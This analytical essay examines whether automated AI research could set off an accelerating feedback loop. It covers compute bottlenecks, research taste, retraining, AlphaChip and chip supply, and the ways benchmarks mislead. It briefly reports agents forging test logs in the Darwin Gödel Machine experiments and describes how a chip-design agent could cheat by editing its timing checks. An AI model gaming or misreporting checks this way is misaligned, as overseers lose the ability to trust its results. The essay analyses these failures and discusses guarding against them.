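Companies still leave that choice to people. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had built an automated research intern. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes agents that help researchers run more experiments while people set the priorities.

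### What an answer costs

Even a researcher with perfect taste has to run experiments to get measurements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while final training runs used only about 10 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models.

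So for every unit of compute OpenAI used on its final runs, it had nine for everything else. That is enough for nine trials as large as the final runs, or 900 trials at a hundredth of the size. If the final runs grow tenfold and the stock of chips stays the same, the company won't have enough compute left for even one full-size trial. The compute needed to answer a research question therefore depends on how large a trial must be before researchers can trust its result.

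Full automation would add an enormous amount of research labour while the compute budget stayed fixed. Even if agents wrote every experiment perfectly, they could still have to wait for chips, but they could also think harder about which experiments to run. How far this extra labour could make up for scarce compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which economists use to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about 2 per cent more compute per worker.

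The standard formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Let *K* be experimental compute, *L* research labour and *F* the research effort they produce together. Then

*F* = [*γ* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The weight *γ* sets the relative importance of compute. The formula would divide by zero at σ = 1, but its limit there is *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*). Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then *ρ* is −1 and *F* is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. The table shows other cases.

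| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1-fold | 1-fold |
| 0.5 | about 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | about 7.5-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | none |
| 2 | about 30-fold | none |

When σ is below one, the inputs are complements and fixed compute eventually puts a ceiling on research effort. The ceiling can still be very high if σ is only slightly below one, so finding that σ is less than one wouldn't rule out a long burst of rapid progress.

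In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what σ implies for the feedback loop. They put the CES formula into the Jones model, with a fixed stock of chips and AI labour that grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. If σ is above one, growth becomes explosive when the returns to research, λ/β, exceed one. If σ is exactly one and the weights are equal, the returns must exceed two. If σ is below one, explosive growth requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

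### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ by estimating how much more compute a company uses per worker when compute gets cheaper relative to labour. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used in training.

In their baseline version, the input to research is raw compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. With that value, 100 times the labour would produce about 35 times the research effort in the worked example. In the other version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without more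 experiments.

The estimates differ because the price of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models grow a thousandfold, a full-size experiment costs a hundred times more. Over the period studied, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

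Each version has a serious weakness. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, but it moved σ from 2.58 to about zero. The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. In one check, Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently and got 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

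The version based on experiments has a bigger problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This gives every company the same number of full-size experiments in every year, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. The assumed ratio is also far from Epoch AI's estimate that research uses nine times as much compute as training, perhaps because the two sources define research and training differently. A constant error would not affect σ, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the estimate could be badly wrong.

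The choice between the versions matters more than either number. Automated labour may make a lot of progress on existing chips if researchers can learn what they need from small models. But if every important idea needs a test near frontier scale, even an unlimited supply of highly capable agents could spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

### Algorithms that need scale

The history of algorithmic progress gives some support to the second possibility. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pre-training algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold for small models, figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At those rates, five years of progress would bring a gain of about 98-fold for large models and 7.6-fold for small ones.

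So part of what researchers count as better algorithms may depend on having more compute. The usual assumption is that capability *C* equals *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute, so doubling efficiency is as good as doubling compute. Cunningham and colleagues set out an extreme alternative:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *A* and *T* are both 100, so *C* is 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves *C* unchanged, because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms. If *T* then doubles to 200, *C* rises to 40,000. Under these assumptions, an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep finding better algorithms without improving its models.

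Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. A company that expects ten times more compute next year has little reason to perfect this year's small training run. If chips became scarce, it would direct its research towards methods that use them more efficiently, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

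Both readings fit the past equally well, because nobody has done frontier AI research with a fixed amount of compute. The NanoGPT speedrun, which uses a small model and fixed chips, comes closest to a test. Its 31-fold speedup in under two years is far more than 1.5-fold a year, but all except a factor of 1.6 came from techniques that already existed elsewhere. The speedrun shows that people can make rapid progress at small scale for a while, but not that they could do so without ideas from elsewhere.

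### Smaller trials

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that fixed compute would slow research, but doubt that it would stop progress from accelerating. They measure the returns to software research as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress would accelerate if this number were above 1. Their best guess is between about 1 and 4, which they lower to between about 0.5 and 2 when hardware is held constant. They based the reduction on judgement rather than estimating it from data, so their case depends on how sound their replies to the compute objection are.

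They point out that better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This is true of experiments at a fixed level of capability. But if efficiency doubles and the company uses the gain to build a more capable model with the same compute, a trial at the new frontier takes as much compute as one at the old frontier did. The company can run twice as many trials only if it experiments on models that are no longer its best.

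Researchers could also experiment on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Whitfill and Wu include extrapolation in their model and find that it raises the number of useful experiments without changing the conditions for explosive growth. A thousandfold reduction in compute is a large but one-time gain, so extrapolation could keep a loop accelerating only if AI systems kept getting better at it.

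Predicting how one design will perform at a larger size is also easier than predicting which of two designs will perform better. Suppose design A's error falls by 10 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. Design B's error starts 10 per cent higher but falls by 15 per cent each time. A has the lower error with the original compute and with ten times as much, but B has the lower error with a hundred times as much. A researcher who looked only at which design won each small trial would discard B.

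Comparing the rates of improvement would show B catching up. Trials at the two smaller sizes would use 11 units of compute per design, compared with 100 for a full-size trial. So small trials can reveal methods that suit large models, provided the trends stay smooth and the noise in each trial is smaller than the difference between designs. They can't reveal methods whose benefits appear only above a certain size. Given the work of Gundlach and colleagues, it is risky to assume that such methods are rare.

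Forethought suggests that research could also move towards work that needs little compute, such as prompting, fine-tuning and building better agents around an existing model. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that this can work, but there is presumably a limit to how much an agent's tools can improve a fixed model.

### Better-chosen trials

Abundant AI labour could also make each experiment more informative. Forethought imagines agents that remove bugs before a run starts, study every result in depth and stop an experiment as soon as it has answered the question. *TasteVal*, which appeared more than a year later, is the best evidence for this argument. It shows a model matching a strong expert's results with less than half the experimental compute.

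This matters because better taste multiplies *K*, the scarce input in the CES formula, so it can relieve a bottleneck that more researchers cannot. If σ is 0.5, raising labour 100-fold roughly doubles research effort, and any further labour adds almost nothing. If the agents' taste also gives them a compute multiplier of 2.3, research effort rises about 4.5-fold. Even if σ were zero, it would rise 2.3-fold.

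Some of that advantage takes compute that *TasteVal* doesn't count, namely what the Researcher uses for thinking. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, of which the H100 accounted for at most $100, so running the agents cost at least 1.8 times as much as running the experiments. Further thinking seems to help a little. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient for 53 per cent more money. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement.

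Reasoning would be much better value in a frontier laboratory. If an experiment used a thousand times as much compute, the same $182 of reasoning would guide $100,000 of chip time. But nobody has shown that the multiplier stays the same at that scale. It also applies to experiments run one after another, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on one chip. That doesn't necessarily mean a company running thousands of experiments in parallel could use half as many chips.

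For any given set of problems, there is a limit to how much a researcher can improve at choosing experiments. The researcher reaches it when they can predict results so well that only surprising experiments are worth running. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. The latest models had closed about half the gap between assuming that nothing would change and the best prediction that random variation allows, so the choice of experiments can still improve a good deal. If the trend continues, future models will close 90 per cent of the gap by about October 2030.

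Taste may also depend on the experiments it is supposed to replace. The essay *Research is exploration* argues that researchers develop taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that taste loses value as the field moves into unfamiliar territory. If a method that worked for one generation of models starts to fail in the next, an agent can't learn this by thinking about old results. In a fast-moving loop with fixed compute, each new generation would have fewer experiments behind it, just as old lessons were going out of date. *TasteVal* can't measure this effect because each task lasts 40 chip-hours and the problem stays the same throughout.

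### The time it takes to retrain

An agent that discovers a better training method doesn't become more capable until somebody uses that method to train a new model, which can take months. This delay would limit the feedback loop even if experiments needed no computing power.

Forethought replies that efficiency gains can shorten training as well as improve the result. In its example, a training run takes two months, and researchers then make training 30 times more efficient. The company can use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. If every generation repeated this, the runs would take 60 days, then 20, then about 7, and so on. All the runs together would take 90 days, so retraining would delay an explosion without preventing it.

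The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are demanding. If efficiency triples each year, as it has recently, a 30-fold gain takes about 3.1 years to find, so two months of training adds little delay. Retraining becomes the bottleneck only when research is already moving much faster. Shortening training runs also uses up part of the efficiency gain, about a third in the example when measured in doublings, which leaves two thirds for making the model more capable.

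It also isn't enough for each run to be shorter than the last. Runs of 60, 45, 40 and 37.5 days get steadily shorter, but if the pattern continues, they never fall below 30 days. This would happen if part of the process took a fixed time, such as finding out why a large run had crashed or testing a finished model before using it. With a 30-day minimum, the company could train at most about 12 generations a year. Progress could still be extremely fast if each generation were much better than the last, but shorter runs could no longer speed it up.

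Companies could avoid some of this delay by improving a model without training it from scratch. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning can start from existing weights, and new tools take effect at once. Retraining is therefore the weakest part of the objection from compute. It delays the use of large pre-training improvements in further research, but researchers may not find those improvements at all without enough compute for experiments.

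### Varying labour and compute on purpose

Past data can't settle how well labour replaces compute, because companies increased both at once. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued for testing it directly in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, describe how a company could do this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress.

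Such a trial would be expensive, so they suggest two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of hiring more people, or it could ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably not be precise enough to estimate σ. With equal weights in the CES formula, doubling labour alone raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1, and 1.46-fold if it is 2. Managers could not guess accurately enough to tell these apart. With ten times the labour, the figures are 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3, and with a hundred times they are about 2, 10 and 30. The trial therefore needs a very large increase in labour, which only AI can supply at a reasonable price.

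If a hundred copies of one agent achieve little more than ten, compute may be scarce, or the extra copies may be proposing the same easy improvements as the others. A company could tell which by giving some of the larger teams more compute and checking whether they achieve more than the other large teams. It could also ask some teams to improve a small model and others a large one. If scarce compute held back the teams working on the large model much more, that would support Whitfill and Wu's version based on frontier experiments, and so the view that automated researchers will need many more chips.

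## Hardware design and chip production

If automated research runs short of computing power, AI could help supply more. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chip designs and manufacturing methods, so each chip does more work. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the raw materials and building and running the factories.

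A better chip design can often go straight to an existing factory, but producing enough chips to matter takes many months. A new factory takes years to build. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, chip technology second and chip production last. Chip technology is harder to automate than software research because much of what chip engineers know is learned through apprenticeship and their experiments are physical. Automating production would also require advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

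### From specification to working silicon

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do, how fast, and with how much power. Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data move through the chip at each tick of its clock. Software turns the code into a network of logic gates. Physical design sets the position of each component and the routes of the wires between them. At tape-out, the company sends the finished layout to a factory, which prints the circuit onto silicon wafers layer by layer.

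| Stage | What checks the work | Time for one check | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | review by engineers and customers | days to weeks | small if they catch it here, possibly the whole project if not |
| RTL code | simulation, formal proof, trials on reprogrammable chips | minutes to days | new code and a repeat of the tests |
| Physical design | analysis of timing, power and wiring | up to three days | a new layout, sometimes new RTL code |
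| Fabrication | test chips and electrical tests on wafers | about 12 to 20 weeks | scrapped wafers or another production run |
| Finished chip | real programs at a range of voltages and temperatures | weeks to months | a workaround in software, or a redesign and another production run |

The three days for physical design come from *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), which says that designers wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate one layout. For fabrication, *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2021 industry account that gives an average of about 12 weeks, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. The other times vary widely with the size of the chip.

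Each check is narrow. A simulation shows how the design behaves only on the inputs chosen for it. Timing analysis shows whether signals arrive before the next clock tick, but not whether the chip does the right calculation. Errors therefore get through. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, only 14 per cent of chip projects reported success with their first silicon, and 75 per cent ran late. A vendor sponsored the survey and the companies assessed themselves, so the figures are approximate.

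As with software, an AI agent that can edit the checks can cheat, for example by lowering the required clock speed to remove a timing error. Wang proposes letting the agent read the tests and constraints but not change them, and treating any change as a new specification that a person must approve. An agent can't fake whether a finished chip works, but by then the company has already paid to make it.

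### AlphaChip and its critics

The best-known attempt to automate part of this process concerns physical design. Mirhoseini, Goldie and other researchers at Google trained a neural network to position macros, which are a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory. Google later named the system AlphaChip. The network places the macros one at a time on a grid, and a conventional algorithm then fits the much smaller logic gates around them. The full evaluation is too slow to repeat after every attempt, so the network learns from a quick estimate:

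reward = −(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion) − 0.01 × (density)

Shorter wires tend to save time and power. Congestion means too many wires run through the same area. The researchers first trained the network on 20 blocks from earlier designs, then gave it up to six hours on each new block.

The AlphaChip paper, published in *Nature*, describes the results as "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The data for the five TPU blocks are more mixed. AlphaChip's worst timing violation was smaller than the human designers' on all five blocks, but its total timing violation was larger on three. Its layouts used less power on three blocks and more on two. The blocks were proprietary, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

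Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that it did not beat conventional ones. That September, *Nature* attached an editor's note to the Google paper. A day later, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023), the journal withdrew an accompanying article by Andrew Kahng, one of the San Diego researchers. Kahng had reviewed the Google paper before publication but had since changed his assessment.

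In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) reply that the San Diego group had not tested Google's method. The group had skipped pre-training on earlier designs, the method's main advantage. On one public processor design, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one produced in 6. The group had also used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many graphics chips, stopped training too early, and chosen designs for outdated manufacturing technology. In a blind test inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, though licence terms prevent Google from publishing the comparison. *Nature* completed a second review in 2024, removed its note and published an addendum that upheld the original paper.

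The San Diego group then repeated its work with most of these objections in mind. In the latest version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which runs to November 2025, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used Google's own pre-trained network, about ten times as many computing processes as before, twice as much training, and designs for a modern 7-nanometre manufacturing process. They tested three designs in each of three manufacturing processes. A commercial tool produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in all nine cases. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which to keep, did so in seven. AlphaChip had a smaller total timing violation than annealing in six of the nine cases. But on one design it used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing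 and fewer than three for the commercial tool.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the reward on 30 layouts that it rated highly, comparing its ranking with measurements made after all the wires were in place. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the rankings agreed at 0.40 for wire length but at less than 0.1 for the two measures of timing. Past a certain quality, a better score barely predicts whether the chip will run on time, and a stronger search algorithm would not fix this problem.

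Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own work, and Kahng helped create one of the conventional tools that AlphaChip was originally claimed to beat. I expect outsiders to give more weight to the public tests because anyone with the software can repeat them, and Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results by November 2025.

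The best evidence for AlphaChip is that Google uses it. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls these layouts superhuman, and Goldie has since counted a fourth generation. Google is unlikely to put bad layouts into a multi-billion-dollar product, but their use doesn't show that another method would have done worse. AI has helped to lay out the chips that train AI, so the loop is closed in a literal sense, but it is much less clear how much extra computing the layouts provide.

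### How far newer designs have got

Companies now claim that AI can design whole chips, and the simplest way to judge these claims is to check which stage of development each chip has reached.

A startup says AI agents designed the Frostbite processor from scratch, but the only results are from before manufacture. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, gives its performance per watt as 4.59 times that of an in-order core, a simple kind of processor that runs instructions strictly in sequence. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the figure was 3.83 times. Even the lower figure is a large gain, though an in-order core is a modest baseline.

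Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI system had designed and verified an AI chip, Redwood, in under two weeks, working from a specification written by two people. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, a chip with circuits that users can reconfigure. This test is good evidence that the logic works, but it can't show how fast Redwood would run or how much power it would use if it were manufactured as its own chip.

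OpenAI and Broadcom's Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, reached tape-out in about nine months, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). The article puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months and credits AI with bringing it below a year. One fast project can't show how much of the time saved was due to AI, since Broadcom is an experienced chip designer and nobody ran the same project without AI.

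Makers of chip design software report even larger gains on parts of the work. Wang cites Synopsys's claim of reaching validated RTL code up to 50 times faster, and Cadence's claim that a validation loop fell from five weeks to less than a day. These are the vendors' own figures for tasks they selected, and neither measures the time to deliver a chip.

AlphaChip's creators founded Ricursive Intelligence, which Huxiu reports is valued at $4 billion. The company aims to improve AI and the hardware it runs on in tandem. Its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a version of the language model behind its chip design platform. The model's headline score is for agentic coding, which is relevant to writing RTL code but doesn't measure the quality of its chip designs.

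A lack of training data may hold all these companies back. Huxiu points out that established chip companies keep most real designs, and the experience that went into them, in-house. A startup can't easily find out why a rival's chip failed, even though it can generate any number of practice circuits.

### Why good feedback can still mean a slow loop

Finished chips provide some of the most trustworthy feedback in AI research, but they do so rarely. Suppose each software cycle takes three months and improves performance by 10 per cent. Eight cycles over two years would raise performance by a factor of 1.1⁸, or about 2.14. A single two-year hardware cycle that doubles performance would achieve about the same.

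After one year, the software is already 46 per cent better and can help with the next round of research, while the new hardware has contributed nothing. If one software cycle fails, the gain over two years is still 1.95-fold, whereas a serious fault in the chip means no gain until a corrected version arrives.

A new chip design also doesn't speed up the chips a company already owns. If a company has 100 old chips and buys 100 new ones that are twice as fast, it has the equivalent of 300 old chips. Buying 100 more of the old model would have given it 200, so the better design raises its total capacity by 50 per cent, not 100. Better software can often run on all of the company's chips at once.

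AI can shorten the hardware cycle, mainly the part before tape-out. Wang describes a hypothetical project in which fabrication takes 20 per cent of the time and testing the finished chip takes 10 per cent. Wang assumes that AI makes specification and coding 4 times faster, verification twice as fast and physical design 1.25 times as fast, and barely changes the rest. After a small allowance for extra checking, the whole project is only 1.47 times faster. Even if everything before fabrication took no time, the remaining 30 per cent would limit the speedup to about 3.3 times.

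Factories have so far gained less from AI than design offices have. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys report speeding up some calculations for masks, the templates for printing circuits, by 40 to 60 times, but the wafers still go through the same physical steps. Wang also cites an industry analysis that credits AI with 3 to 5 per cent more output from factory equipment in selected uses.

### Could the hardware loops sustain acceleration?

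A slow feedback loop can still accelerate if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Forethought estimates the chance that each loop could accelerate on its own, once AI has automated all the relevant work, at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

Software is close to the threshold for accelerating progress, which is one doubling of output for each doubling of research labour. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so software could easily be below the threshold.

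The record for chips looks much stronger. Each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. This is consistent with the finding by Bloom and colleagues that chip progress needs ever more researchers, because ideas became harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to cancel the gains. They found an 18-fold rise in research effort over about four decades, which is just over four doublings. If chip density doubled about every two years in that period, it doubled about 20 times, which again gives a ratio of about five.

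Forethought still gives chip technology only 65 per cent, partly because AI would double only the cognitive work, while the historical ratio covers all the inputs to research, including laboratories, equipment and test wafers. A shortage of these could hold back automated engineers, much as a shortage of experimental compute could hold back software researchers. Chips are also closer to their physical limits than they were, so the historical ratio may not hold.

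The case for a feedback loop in chip production rests more on logic than on data. If robots can build everything needed to make chips, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. That alone gives steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots would make it accelerate. The weak point is the assumption that robots can build every input. If robots and factories account for 90 per cent of the elasticity of output, and something fixed, such as suitable land, accounts for the other 10 per cent, then doubling the robots and factories multiplies output by only 2^0.9, or 1.87. Technology would have to improve by about 7 per cent with each doubling to restore steady growth. That seems achievable, and Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarce raw materials in the past. But the argument also depends on robots that can do all the physical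 work in the supply chain, which do not yet exist.

Forethought calls these numbers very rough and leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The numbers are also probabilities that the loop would accelerate, and an accelerating loop can still be slow. If chip output took four years to double, then 3.6 years, then 3.24, it would take almost 11 years to grow eightfold.

### What limits the supply of chips

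The computing power used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than chip performance. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that effective training compute, which combines physical computing power with algorithmic efficiency, had been growing about tenfold a year by early 2025. If efficiency tripled each year, physical computing power grew about 3.3-fold. Chips that double in performance every two years would provide only 1.4-fold growth a year, so the remaining factor of about 2.4 must have come from using more chips or running them for longer. People achieved this growth mostly by spending more money, without robots that build factories, and it can continue only while revenue or investors pay for it.

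However much companies spend, they can't buy more AI chips than factories can make. Each chip needs a processor, stacks of fast memory, and a specialised packaging process to join them. Suppose factories have the capacity to produce processors for 10 million AI chips a year, produce memory for 8 million, and package 6 million. Companies will get 6 million chips. If AI doubled the output of processors, they would get no more, while a 10 per cent increase in packaging capacity would give them another 600,000.

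Finished chips then need electricity. A data centre must have generators or a grid connection, along with transformers and cooling, and these can take longer to arrive than the chips. A site with a fixed power supply can still double its computing capacity without new construction by replacing all its chips with ones that do twice as much work per watt.

A shortage of packaging or power would slow the feedback loops long before physical limits did. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold before it reaches Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use to erase a bit of information. At one doubling every two years, these improvements would take about 13 and 40 years respectively. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. These estimates are speculative.

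Export controls affect who can use chips as well as how many exist. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese laboratory may be short of compute even when chips are plentiful elsewhere. Controls on manufacturing equipment also make it harder to build competing factories. The chip technology loop is especially exposed to these controls because it depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. A government in any of these places could interrupt the loop, even if AI produced very good chip designs.

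## Benchmarks as the test of progress, and how they mislead

Chip designers eventually learn from finished silicon whether a design works, but developers of AI software rely mostly on benchmark scores, which arrive within minutes or days. The synthetic data, code search and automated experiment loops all keep whatever scores best, so faults in the scoring affect what they keep. Larger searches make those faults more serious, because selecting for a high score favours anything that raises it, including errors.

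Benchmark scores can mislead in four ways, which need different remedies. The first is selection on noise, which means choosing a candidate whose score was partly luck. The second is contamination, where the training data included the test or its answers. The third is saturation, where the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. The fourth is reward hacking, as when agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments forged their test logs.

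| Failure | Does repeating the same test help? | Does a new test help? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on noise | yes | yes |
| Contamination | no | yes, if its answers stay secret |
| Saturation | slightly | yes, if it is harder |
| Reward hacking | no | only if it lacks the flaw that the system exploited |

### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 changes to a training program. Their true effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point, and each measurement adds a random error with the same spread. The best measured gain will be about 4.6 points. On average only half of that is real, because the score is the sum of two equally variable parts and gives no clue as to which was unusually large. If *σ*<sub>q</sub> is the spread of true quality and *σ*<sub>e</sub> the spread of the error, the expected share of error in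 the winner's lead is

*σ*<sub>e</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>q</sub>² + *σ*<sub>e</sub>²)

The winner still improves the program by about 2.3 points. The best of the 1,000 changes would have improved it by about 3.2, but the system has probably discarded it.

Luck matters more as a program matures and the remaining improvements get smaller. If the spread of true effects falls to a third of the spread of measurement errors, error makes up 90 per cent of the winner's lead. In the original example, measuring every change four times cuts the share of error to 20 per cent and raises the winner's real gain to 2.9 points, for four times the compute. Retesting only the winner takes far less compute and gives an unbiased estimate of its gain, though it doesn't find a better change. METR retested winners in its speedrun test, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared.

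When errors follow a bell curve, a larger search still helps. Testing a million changes instead of 1,000 would raise the winner's real gain from 2.3 to 3.4 points. Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one change in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its score without improving its quality. A search of 1,000 changes has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. A search of 100,000 will almost certainly include several, and one of them will get the highest score.

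### Tests that leak and tests that run out

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems, in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of models' programming skill. The company stopped using it in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to benchmark problems leaking into training data and to flawed tests, some of which rejected correct solutions.

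Leaked answers raise scores. A model that can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's problems will score 68 per cent if it has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. Flawed tests usually lower scores, but they can also increase the benefit of a leak. When a test requires a detail that is missing from the problem description, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that works out a correct fix. A model that has memorised a solution may also reproduce it in synthetic training data for its successor, which could pass on the advantage even if the developers have removed the original.

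OpenAI later found similar flaws in another set of coding problems. The tests in open-source projects check one particular change, so they can wrongly reject other solutions. Even when a test is sound, scores depend on the model's setup as well as the model itself. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the models' tools, environments and token limits.

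METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. Its main problem has been saturation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few tasks were long enough to show where the model would start to fail.

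METR has since added much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spanned about 13 months of progress.

Changing the tasks also changes the measured trend. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which turns a 10-fold rise over a year into a 17-fold rise for the same models. Uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks affects the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, though a systematic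 error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A time horizon could rise sharply as models move through a range where difficulty increases slowly, even if the pace of research stays the same.

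### Code that passes its tests and still isn't good enough

A test can be sound, secret and hard, and still check only part of what people want. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Almost all had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

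The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided the AI agents' approval rates by 68 per cent, so that a raw rate of 34 per cent counts as 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the original problem. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the automatic tests.

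The agents had only one attempt and, unlike most human contributors, no chance to respond to criticism. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025. The maintainers' ratings rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference was not statistically significant when METR included only models that had led the field on release. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap between ratings and test scores, but only weak evidence that it is growing.

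An agent can pass tests without cheating and still write code that other people would struggle to maintain. If its training rewards only passing tests, it gains nothing by making the code maintainable.

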